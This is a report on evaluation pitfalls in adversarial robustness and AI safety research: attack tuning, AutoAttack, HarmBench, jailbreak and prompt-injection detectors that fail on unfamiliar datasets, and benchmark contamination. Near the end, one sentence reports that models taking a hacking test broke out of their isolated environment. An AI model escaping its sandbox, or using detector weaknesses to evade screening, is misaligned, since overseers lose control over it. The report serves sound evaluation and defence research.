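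### Choosing a defence with a weak attack

A small extension of the earlier notation shows why this kind of tuning is hard to notice. Let $a(d,A)$ be the accuracy of defence $d$ on fresh inputs under attack $A$, and $\mathrm{RA}(d)$ its true robust accuracy. Then

$$a(d,A)=\mathrm{RA}(d)+g(d,A),\qquad g(d,A)\ge 0,$$

where $g(d,A)$ is the share of inputs on which $A$ fails although some allowed alteration would have worked. A defender who keeps the defence with the highest accuracy under $A$ is selecting partly for robustness and partly for a large $g$, which means selecting for defences that happen to obstruct this attack.

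This resembles picking a defence because the test inputs happened to favour it, except that adding more inputs doesn't reduce the bias. Suppose 20 defences are equally robust, and $g$ varies between them with a standard deviation of 5 points. By the best-of-$k$ formula, the winner's $g$ exceeds the average by about 9 points, whether the test set has 200 images or 2 million.

A spread of 5 points is plausible. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran projected gradient descent on 43 models, changing only the loss that the attack maximized. Average robust accuracy was 54.8% with the usual loss and 50.4% with an alternative. On individual models, switching between two of the losses changed robust accuracy by as much as 21 points.

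Detectors trained and tested on the same attack are an extreme case. A team might alter thousands of training images with projected gradient descent, train a detector to tell them from clean images, and test it on fresh images altered in the same way. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, this attack moves each pixel up or down by a fixed step, so the changes tend to come in a few typical sizes. A detector could learn to recognise only those sizes and nothing about other alterations. The measured detection rate would be correct for this attack, but the rate for another attack could be close to zero. Like tuning a backdoor defence on the real trigger, this training uses a sample of the attack that a real defender would not have.

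A team with several attacks can split them as it splits its images, using some to train the detector, others to choose its settings and at least one only for the final score. Variants of one algorithm should stay in the same group, since otherwise the held-out attack will closely resemble one used in training or tuning.

### What AutoAttack's fixed settings achieve

Someone who evaluates their own defence has little incentive to keep tuning the attack once it seems to fail. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack, the sequence of four attacks that RobustBench uses, so that the evaluator has no settings to choose.

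Two of the four are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their step size automatically. They start with steps of twice the perturbation limit, so that the search covers the whole allowed region. At fixed checkpoints, they halve the step if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size, and then restart from the best point found. The only remaining setting is the number of iterations, which AutoAttack fixes at 100.

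Croce and Hein also replaced the loss in one of these versions. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends on the scale of the scores $s_i$ that a network gives to each class. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 changes none of the network's decisions, but it can make the gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. In one published CIFAR-10 model, the gradient vanished for almost every pixel. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make the attack work much better. The new loss, in its basic form, is

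$$\frac{\max_{i\neq y}s_i-s_y}{s_{(1)}-s_{(3)}},$$

where $s_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Any constant that multiplies all the scores cancels.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 points. These drops measure how weak the original attacks were, but they don't show how many teams had also used a weak attack to choose between versions of their defence.

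Fixed settings stop an evaluator from under-tuning the attack, and they make comparisons fairer because every defence faces the same effort. A defender can still tune against AutoAttack itself, and a defence that happens to obstruct its four attacks will appear more robust than it is. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

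Using several attacks gives some protection. For a 2019 defence by Mustafa and colleagues, Zimmermann and colleagues list a robust accuracy of 32.3% under the original attack, 8.2% under AutoAttack's version of projected gradient descent, and 0.7% under FAB, another of AutoAttack's four attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses an automatic search to decide which attacks to combine, with AutoAttack's components as building blocks. Such a search is also a form of tuning, so the resulting combination needs testing on defences not used in the search.

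### Attacks built for one defence

Some defences contain parts that standard attacks don't target. A detector is the clearest example, because a successful attack must both fool the classifier and avoid being rejected by the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues note that many evaluations of detectors use attacks that don't account for the detector.

Zimmermann and colleagues examined one such case, a 2020 defence by Yang and colleagues, with the detector set to reject 5% of clean images. The original evaluation had reported a robust accuracy of 99%, using an attack aimed only at the classifier. When Zimmermann and colleagues used an adaptive attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector, robust accuracy fell below 12%. Handling the test images more carefully would not have revealed this drop of at least 87 points. By comparison, choosing a checkpoint on test images changed the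 result by only 0.2 points in the experiment by Rice and colleagues.

Tailoring an attack to a defence is not leakage if the threat model gives the attacker access to the defence, even though it may resemble tuning on the test set. Optimising the attack on each test image is not leakage either.

Adaptive attacks make defences harder to compare, because each defence faces a different attack and the result depends on the attacker's skill and patience. A defence that scores 60% against an attack developed in an afternoon may be less robust than one that scores 50% against an attack developed over a month. AutoAttack gives a common reference point, while an adaptive attack targets weaknesses specific to the defence. The lower of the two scores is the better estimate of robustness.

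### Testing the attack on a weakened defence

When even an adaptive attack fails, the defence may be robust or the attack may be poor. Zimmermann and colleagues distinguish between these explanations by running the attack on a deliberately weakened copy of the defence.

For each test image, they train the copy's new last layer to distinguish random alterations well inside the perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ from random alterations exactly at the limit. They skip the image if the layer can't separate the two kinds perfectly. If it can, each alteration at the limit is an allowed change that alters the decision. The test score is the share of images for which the original attack finds such a change, and an attack needs a score of at least 0.95 to pass.

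Detectors need two versions of the test, and an attack must pass both. The regular version plants adversarial examples that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector could pass this version if the detector rejects very little, so the inverted version requires the attack to find examples that the detector rejects.

The original evaluations of 11 of the 13 defences failed. One of the lowest scores, 0.04, was for the evaluation of a 2021 defence by Sarkar and colleagues, which had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%. The low score led Zimmermann and colleagues to find a bug that kept changing part of the network during the attack. After they fixed it and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0 on the test and robust accuracy fell to at most 1%. For the detector by Yang and colleagues, the original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions,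 and the adaptive attack scored 0.99.

In one of the two flawed evaluations that passed the test, the attack tried to move the network's output away from the label it had predicted rather than from the correct label, so on some misclassified images it corrected the network's mistake. The test missed this bug because the weakened copies never misclassify an unaltered image. In the other evaluation, the copies were so easy to fool that even random alterations succeeded on more than 75% of images.

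An attack can fail the test and still give a useful result. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested a stronger attack on each of the 13 defences. These attacks all lowered robust accuracy by at least 12 points, yet four of them failed the test. An even better attack probably exists for those four defences. All 13 original evaluations were flawed, so the study gives only indirect evidence of how often the test would reject a sound evaluation.

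The test itself has a difficulty setting. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. This alone would eventually let nearly any attack pass, so they also require the attack to do much better than random alterations do in a similar number of tries.

### How benchmarks of harmful requests divide their prompts

Image researchers took their test sets from ordinary machine learning, but research on attacks against chatbots began without a convention of using held-out test sets. Mazeika and colleagues found that, apart from a 2023 competition that some of them had organised, no earlier evaluation of automated attacks had an official set of held-out requests.

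HarmBench splits its 510 requests into 100 for development and 410 for testing. Its rules forbid tuning an attack or a defence on the test requests or on requests with the same meaning. The second condition matters because a paraphrase of a test request can leak almost as much as the original.

HarmBench also holds out the judge, the program that decides whether a chatbot has complied with a harmful request. Many attacks use a judge during their search, and several earlier papers used the same judge for the final score, which rewards an attack for exploiting the judge's mistakes. HarmBench therefore provides one judge for development, which agrees with human labels 88.6% of the time, and another for scoring, which agrees 93.2% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues consider the two judges different enough to keep the final score valid. But the development judge also made 26 of the scoring judge's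 41 mistakes, so an attack tuned to exploit the development judge could still get an inflated final score.

The split holds out requests but not attacks. A developer can follow the rules on requests and still train a model against all 16 text methods on the development requests, then score it with the same 16 on the test requests.

Many prompt sets are also very small. Most of the earlier evaluations that Mazeika and colleagues surveyed had fewer than 100 distinct requests, and two well-known attack papers used the same 50. With 50 requests, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 7.1 percentage points, and picking the best of 20 equally good, unrelated attacks would overstate the chosen attack's success rate by about 13 points. With HarmBench's 320 text requests for testing, these figures fall to 2.8 and 5.2 points.

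### Leaving whole datasets out

Many chatbots use a separate classifier to screen incoming text for jailbreaks and prompt injections. Jailbreaks are prompts written to make the model ignore its safety training, and prompt injections are instructions hidden in material that the model has to read, such as an email. Developers usually train these classifiers on a mixture of public datasets and test them on other prompts from the same datasets, so the test prompts have the same sources, formats and attack styles as the training prompts.

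In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works at the security company Zenity, measured what this convention hides. Fomin collected 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and merged two closely related datasets, leaving 17. The classifier was a linear model that took a language model's internal activations as input. In ordinary cross-validation, every dataset contributes to both the training and test data. For leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, Fomin trained on 16 datasets and tested on the remaining one, repeating this for each of the 17.

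The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random benign one.

| Language model read by the classifier | Cross-validation | Datasets left out | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

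For Llama, the share of pairs in the wrong order rose about 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%. The AUC was 0.997 on the official test splits of the six datasets that have them, so an ordinary test set didn't reveal the problem.

The drop varied between datasets. Accuracy on one fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when Fomin left it out of training, while accuracy on another fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The drop also depended on the language model. When Fomin left out InjecAgent, a set of injections aimed at AI agents, the classifier caught 98.9% of that set's prompts using Llama's activations and none using those of the smaller Qwen model.

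The classifiers may be learning to recognise datasets. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so for those 11, identifying the source also gives the label. A second classifier, trained to identify the source of each prompt, reached up to 96.6% accuracy. But this can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that mix malicious and benign prompts. Removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets hardly changed the AUC, and Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the drop. Seven standard remedies changed the results on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

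Two details of the method affect the size of the drop, in opposite directions. Fomin reports choosing which layer of each language model to read by its accuracy on the left-out datasets. This is tuning on test data, and it makes the left-out scores slightly too high. The effect is probably small, since two layers of Llama differed by only half a point in accuracy. The AUC pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, whose scales may differ, which could make the left-out AUC too low.

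The large number of prompts makes the results look more precise than they are. Fomin's 95% interval for Llama's AUC, 0.911 to 0.915, reflects only the sampling error from drawing 105,000 prompts from these particular datasets. Variation between datasets is much larger. Accuracy on the 17 left-out datasets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%, with a mean of 80.6%. If they were a random sample of possible datasets, the mean would have a standard error of about 4 points. But they were included because they were public, so that figure understates the uncertainty.

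Leaving out a dataset often but not always leaves out an attack style. Fomin warns that the method understates the problem when the remaining datasets were built in a similar way. The method also doesn't test the classifier against attackers who adapt to it.

### Guard models on newly written prompts

Researchers who test somebody else's classifier can't leave datasets out of its training, so they have to find or write prompts that it hasn't seen. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The most accurate model, Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 91.0% on the public prompts but 33.8% on the new ones.

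The raw drops are hard to interpret because the two sets have different shares of benign prompts. About 38% of the public prompts are benign, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a model that accepts nearly everything scores much worse on the new set even if it is equally bad at spotting harm in both. Accuracy on harmful prompts alone can be calculated from Young's totals. The table gives a range because the paper doesn't separate the results for the 10 new benign prompts.

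| Model | All prompts, public | All prompts, new | Harmful only, public | Harmful only, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 90–91 | 29–36 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 84–85 | 37–44 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 32–34 | 24–32 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 21–22 | 19–27 |

The different mix of prompts could account for the whole 26-point drop for LlamaGuard-3-8B, but it accounts for almost none of the drops for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, where at least 40 points remain. Those remaining drops far exceed the new set's margin of error, which Young puts at 8.2 points.

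They still don't measure tuning to public benchmarks alone, because the new prompts were also meant to be harder. Young wrote them in styles expected to succeed and acknowledges that this could bias the comparison. Recht and colleagues dealt with the same problem by copying the original labelling procedure for their new images. A fair test of guard models would need new prompts that are as difficult as the public ones.

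A detector can also fail on new prompts because it was built for a different task. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector from the company ProtectAI had a perfect F1 score (which combines missed attacks and false alarms) on a benchmark that overlaps with public data, but scored zero on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. *GuardNet* attributes the drop to memorisation. However, ProtectAI's detector is meant to detect prompt injections, while JailbreakBench consists of harmful requests and benign counterparts. Fomin also found that the detector flagged none of the harmful requests in his collection. The zero probably reflects this mismatch at least as much as leakage.

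Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, avoid several of these problems. They train on three public datasets and make every decision, including how to design features and set the threshold, without using their three outside test collections. The best detector differed between collections. On one with benign prompts worded to look suspicious, a simple model based on word frequencies performed unexpectedly well compared with much larger ones. However, one outside collection is not fully independent of the training data, which includes AdvBench. The collection takes its harmful prompts from HarmBench, and Mazeika and colleagues modelled some of those on AdvBench.

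Whether a dataset is held out also depends on the classifier. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) tests its detector, PromptGuard, on datasets that differ from PromptGuard's training data. It doesn't report competitors' scores on this test, because the datasets were chosen to be unfamiliar to PromptGuard in particular. Another company's detector might have trained on the same prompts, in which case its score wouldn't measure how well it handles unfamiliar ones.

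## Test examples in the training data, and how common leakage is

A detector trained on the test prompts can score well by memorizing them, and an image classifier can do the same with test images. If the training set contains copies of some test images, a team can report an inflated score even if it chooses every setting on validation data and uses the test set only once.

### Near-duplicates in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

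CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures that its creators gathered automatically from image search engines. The web often holds several versions of a photograph with different cropping or colours, so one version can end up in the training set and another in the test set.

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for test images with duplicates in the training set. They trained a small network on the training images and used its internal features to find the training image closest to each test image. One annotator then inspected the pairs by eye, closest first, and stopped after 20 clearly different pairs in a row. They found 286 test images with duplicates in CIFAR-10 and 891 in CIFAR-100. Most of these came from the same camera shot as their duplicate but were processed differently.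 Including duplicates within the test sets, 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images had a duplicate.

Those figures are probably too low. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht's team inspected the ten nearest training images for every CIFAR-10 test image, using two measures of similarity, and counted about 800 near-duplicates, or 8% of the test set. Barz and Denzler also released ciFAIR, which replaces the duplicates they had found in the test sets with new images. According to *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (2022), many near-duplicates remain in ciFAIR, possibly because the original search considered only each test image's nearest neighbour.

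Suppose a share $d$ of the test images have near copies in the training set. If a network's accuracy is $a$ on the whole test set and $a_{\text{dup}}$ on the duplicated images, its score exceeds its accuracy on the remaining images by

$$\frac{d}{1-d}\,\big(a_{\text{dup}}-a\big).$$

ResNet-110, one of the networks Barz and Denzler tested, had an error of 0% on the CIFAR-10 duplicates and 2.9% on the CIFAR-100 duplicates, compared with 5.3% and 26.1% on the full test sets. By this formula, the duplicates lowered its measured error by about 0.15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on CIFAR-100.

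The published effect is larger. On the ciFAIR versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the same network's error rose by 0.5 and 3.2 points, and the average rises over six networks were 0.41 and 2.73. On CIFAR-10, the rise means that the network misclassified at least 51 of about 325 new images, an error rate of 16% or more. The replacement images therefore seem to have been harder than the rest of the test set, so part of the increase reflects their difficulty rather than lost memorisation.

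The order of the six networks stayed the same on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, two networks that had been 0.01 points apart swapped places.

### How duplicates might affect robust accuracy

Neither team attacked the duplicates, so their effect on robust accuracy is unknown. The formula gives a rough upper limit on this effect if we assume a network is no more robust on near copies of its training images than on the images themselves.

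The table applies this to the logged run by Rice and colleagues and to an early adversarially trained network. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) reports that network's robust accuracy as 46% on test images and nearly 100% on training images. The last two columns show the possible inflation, in percentage points, under each of the two estimates of how many CIFAR-10 test images have a near copy in the training set.

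| Network | Robust accuracy, test | Robust accuracy, training | Inflation, 2.9% duplicates | Inflation, 8% duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged run, best checkpoint | 52.6 | 56.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Logged run, last checkpoint | 48.1 | 63.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Early network | 46 | about 100 | 1.6 | 4.7 |

The real effect is probably smaller. Two near-duplicates may differ by a shift or a colour change much larger than the attacker's 8/255, so robustness learned around one may not extend to the other. But the duplicates favour networks that memorise, so they could hide up to about one percentage point of the robust overfitting in the logged run.

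The effect would be easy to measure, because Barz and Denzler published their list of duplicates and many robust models are public. Anyone could run AutoAttack on these models and compare their robust accuracy with and without the listed images.

### Extra training images from the same source

Adversarial training benefits from much more data than CIFAR-10 provides, and in 2019 several teams independently tried adding unlabelled images. Two of them used Tiny Images. They predicted the labels of the new images with an ordinary classifier, as in the semi-supervised experiment by Rice and colleagues. CIFAR-10 is a subset of Tiny Images, so the pool of extra images contains the test set.

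The lack of true labels offers little protection. Uesato and colleagues start from the fact that a network can fail under attack only if it misclassifies the clean image or changes its prediction when the image is altered:

$$\Pr[\text{wrong under attack}]\;\le\;\Pr[\text{wrong on clean input}]+\Pr[\text{prediction changes under attack}].$$

The last term doesn't involve labels, so a network that trains on unlabelled copies of test images can learn to keep its predictions stable at the points the evaluator will attack. In one of the team's experiments, giving half of the extra images wrong labels lowered robust accuracy by less than 10 points. The guessed labels would usually be right anyway, since the labelling classifier Carmon's team used in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) was 96.0% accurate on the CIFAR-10 test set.

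Both teams filtered out near copies of test images. Uesato and colleagues compared images by GIST features, which summarise a picture's overall layout. Carmon's team removed every image within an $\ell_2$ distance of 2000/255 of a test image, which left 65.8 million candidates. That distance is equivalent to changing every colour value in a picture by about 36 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the filter must also have removed many unrelated images. It could still miss a copy shifted by a few pixels, because shifting a detailed picture changes many pixel values.

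Uesato and colleagues also measured the effect of filtering directly. Robust accuracy was roughly 0.5 to 2 points higher when they removed only exact duplicates than when they used the full filter. Their best network scored 56.3% with the full filter, 3.7 points above TRADES, so a weaker filter could have exaggerated this lead by as much as half. Leakage may not explain the whole difference, since a stricter filter can also discard useful images that only resemble test images. Comparing the gain on test images that had a near copy in the training data with the gain on those that had none would help to separate the effect of leakage from that of losing useful images.

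The benefit of extra data is too large for leftover test copies to explain easily. Carmon's team, using its own attack, measured a robust accuracy of about 62.5% with 500,000 extra images, against 55.3% for TRADES. Smaller differences between extra datasets are harder to interpret. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal's team removed test duplicates and then built a new set of 500,000 Tiny Images, which raised robust accuracy by 0.71 points over the set from Carmon's team. The new selection may have been better, but a difference in duplicate filtering can also produce a gap of that size. Such comparisons should apply the same duplicate filter to both sets.

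Other image collections can contain the test set too. CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same classes as CIFAR-10, includes CIFAR-10 test images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) removed them before using the remaining 260,000 images.

### Images from generative models

Generated images add no test-set leakage if the generator and the classifier that labels the images have learned only from the training set. Let $D$ be the training set, $T$ the test set and $R$ the random numbers used in training and sampling. The generated images and their labels are a function $g(D,R)$. If $D$ and $T$ are independent samples, $g(D,R)$ is independent of $T$, however many images the generator produces. The generator can still reproduce training images that have duplicates in the test set, but that overlap already exists between $D$ and $T$.

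In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal's team used generators trained only on the original training data. Their best network reached 66.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 9 points above the previous best without outside data and slightly above the best earlier model with outside data (65.87%). This is good evidence that robust training benefits from more images even when none of them can be a new copy of a test image.

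The team in that study did use the test set for one purpose, to judge how well four generators covered the real data, by measuring the distance between the generated images and the test images. Choosing a generator this way would be leakage, but probably minor, because the measure uses no test labels. Even choosing among four equally good networks directly by robust test accuracy would add only about 0.15 points to that accuracy if the networks disagreed on 4% of images.

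For *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang's team used far more images, generating tens of millions with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into pictures step by step. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), which reuses images from the same source, confirms that the model had trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. In one run by Wang's team, with 20 million of these images and 1,600 epochs, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 67.14% at the checkpoint with the best validation score and 67.10% at the end. The choice of checkpoint had almost no effect here, whereas it changed robust accuracy by about 8 points in the experiments by Rice and colleagues.

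*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) checked generators for copying by finding each generated image's nearest neighbour among 10,000 training images, the 10,000 test images and the other generated images. A generator that copies its training data should produce too many images whose nearest neighbour is a training image. Near-duplicates across the training and test sets weaken this check, because a copy of a training image may be just as close to that image's near-duplicate in the test set. The study of memorisation in generators mentioned above therefore used CIFAR-10.1, which overlaps less with the training data, as its reference set.

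A generator trained on images from the open web would need the same filtering as Tiny Images, because its training data might include the CIFAR-10 test images. The developer might not publish a list of the images in that data.

### Data snooping in 30 security papers

These cases show how leakage can arise, but not how often. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known survey of that question. They checked 30 papers, published over ten years at four leading security conferences, for ten common mistakes. One is data snooping, which they define as training a model with data that is typically unavailable in practice. They distinguish three kinds of data snooping, and count biased parameter selection separately although they regard it as a special case of data snooping.

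| Mistake | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test snooping | Using the test set in experiments before the final evaluation | Choosing features on the whole dataset |
| Temporal snooping | Ignoring the order in which the data arose | Training a malware detector with features of variants that appeared later |
| Selective snooping | Cleaning the data with information unavailable in practice | Dropping apps that too few virus scanners flag |
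| Biased parameter selection | Letting the final settings depend on the test set | Setting a detection threshold on test data |

Data snooping is defined similarly to leakage in this report, since both depend on what someone could know in the situation the score describes. Arp and colleagues also counted a mistake as absent if the researchers had narrowed their claims to allow for it.

Data snooping was fully present in 17 of the 30 papers (57%) and at least partly present in 22 (73%). Biased parameter selection was fully present in only 3 papers (10%) and at least partly present in 5 (17%). However, 16 papers described their tuning too vaguely for the reviewers to judge, and only 9 were clearly free of it. The share of papers with at least partly biased selection could therefore be anywhere from 17% to 70%. Among the 14 papers that the reviewers could judge, it was 36%.

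Two people reviewed each paper, a third helped to settle disagreements, and they decided doubtful cases in the paper's favour. Agreement before discussion was high, at 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When Arp and colleagues surveyed the papers' authors, 62% of those who replied considered biased parameter selection easy to avoid, while 44% neither agreed nor disagreed that data snooping is easy to avoid.

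These rates don't transfer directly to research on adversarial robustness. About two-thirds of the papers build detectors for things such as malware, network intrusions, software vulnerabilities or online scams. Temporal snooping is a serious risk for a malware detector, because malware changes from month to month, but it hardly applies to CIFAR-10, whose images have no meaningful order. Biased parameter selection can occur in any field, but its rate is the most uncertain in the survey. The 30 papers were also chosen as representative examples rather than drawn at random.

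### Leakage in language-model security research

Some of the same researchers worked on *Chasing Shadows*, a newer survey of research that uses or attacks language models. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 72 papers they judged relevant from eight security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. They looked for nine mistakes, including data leakage, which here covers both fine-tuning on test data and using a model whose original training data may contain the test set.

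The survey gives two figures for leakage, 57% in one section and 65% in another. The 65% consists of 15 papers in which leakage was fully present, 5 in which it was partly present and 27 in which it was "likely present". A paper could fall into the last group if, for instance, its test data had been online before the model's training data was collected. There was explicit evidence of leakage only in the first two groups, which make up 20 papers, or 28%.

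To measure the effect of leakage, Evertz and colleagues fine-tuned a small code model, CodeT5+, to detect vulnerable functions in three datasets. For each dataset, they trained a clean version, then trained others with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the test set added to the training data. Adding 20% raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11, and the score continued to rise almost linearly as the share grew.

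We would expect such a line if the model memorised the leaked examples and did no better on the others. If the line also holds for smaller amounts, leaking 3% of the test set would raise F1 by only 0.01 to 0.02. The experiment leaked exact copies with correct labels, so near copies with guessed labels, as in Tiny Images, might have a smaller effect. The experiment also measured detection without an attacker.

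Just over half of the 72 papers study the security or safety of language models themselves, so they are closer to robustness research than the papers in the earlier survey. The others use language models for tasks such as finding or repairing vulnerabilities. The survey doesn't break the leakage figures down by topic. Leakage into a chatbot's large training set is also a different problem from tuning an image classifier on 10,000 test images. Neither survey gives a comparable count for papers that report robust accuracy.

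### Detecting contamination of public benchmarks

A benchmark is contaminated when a model gets information about the answers without using the ability being tested. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies the ways this can happen by what it takes to prevent them.

| Type | What reaches the model | What can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item itself, even reworded or translated | Keeping the test set private; removing its items from the training data |
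| Derivative | The source from which someone wrote the item | Tracing sources; writing items that combine several of them |
| Temporal | The later outcome that the item asks about | Asking about matters still open when training data collection ended |
| Distributional | The pattern that the items share | Varying the items or generating new ones |
| Acquired | The answer, found during the test | Isolating the model and reviewing its actions |

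A private test set prevents only direct leakage. Distributional leakage is similar to a problem Fomin found with jailbreak detectors, for which new prompts from familiar datasets were much easier than prompts from unfamiliar ones. Contamination of a jailbreak benchmark usually favours the defender. If a chatbot's safety training included the benchmark's requests, it may refuse them while accepting others that are just as harmful.

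The simplest check searches the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test set. It requires access to the training data, which many companies don't publish, and it misses reworded items. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 13 billion parameters reached the level of GPT-4 after training on rephrased test items. For images, comparing a model's internal features catches copies that a pixel-by-pixel comparison would miss, but someone has to decide how similar two pictures must be to count as duplicates. That decision can greatly change the count, as with the 3.3% and 8% reported for CIFAR-10.

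Researchers without the training data can compare a model's results on items published before and after its training cutoff. A sharp drop on the later items suggests contamination. (Evertz and colleagues write that such a drop may indicate the absence of leakage, apparently by mistake.) The drop may also occur because the later items are harder, as with the newly written prompts used to test the guard models, so the comparison needs a control model that cannot have seen either set.

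Another method is to ask the model to complete a test item from its first half. Evertz and colleagues gave seven models the beginnings of 100 commit messages (developers' notes on code changes) and 100 functions from PrimeVul, one of their vulnerability datasets. No model completed any of them, even approximately. They also found none of the relevant code repositories in several large web crawls, and concluded that leakage was unlikely in this case.

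This result makes the survey's 27 "likely" cases less certain, because PrimeVul also consists of public code that a model could plausibly have trained on. But the test can't rule out contamination, because the true rate of recall could still be about 3% after no successes in 100 attempts, and a model can learn which functions are vulnerable without being able to recite them. A useful control would be to train an open model on known items and see how often the method detects them.

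None of these checks detects answers that a model finds during the test, for example by searching the web. Isolating the model normally prevents this, but in July 2026 models taking a test of hacking ability broke out of their isolated environment. Accounts differ on whether this gave them access to the answers. This kind of contamination depends on the individual run, so Angulo and colleagues argue that researchers should report it with each score, with "unknown" as an allowed entry.

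Two outside coders applied the scheme to 41 documents, mostly evaluation papers and material released by seven organisations. No document dealt with all five types. The coders often disagreed, with a median agreement of 0.21 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the scheme's finer distinctions are not yet reliable enough to count how often each type occurs.
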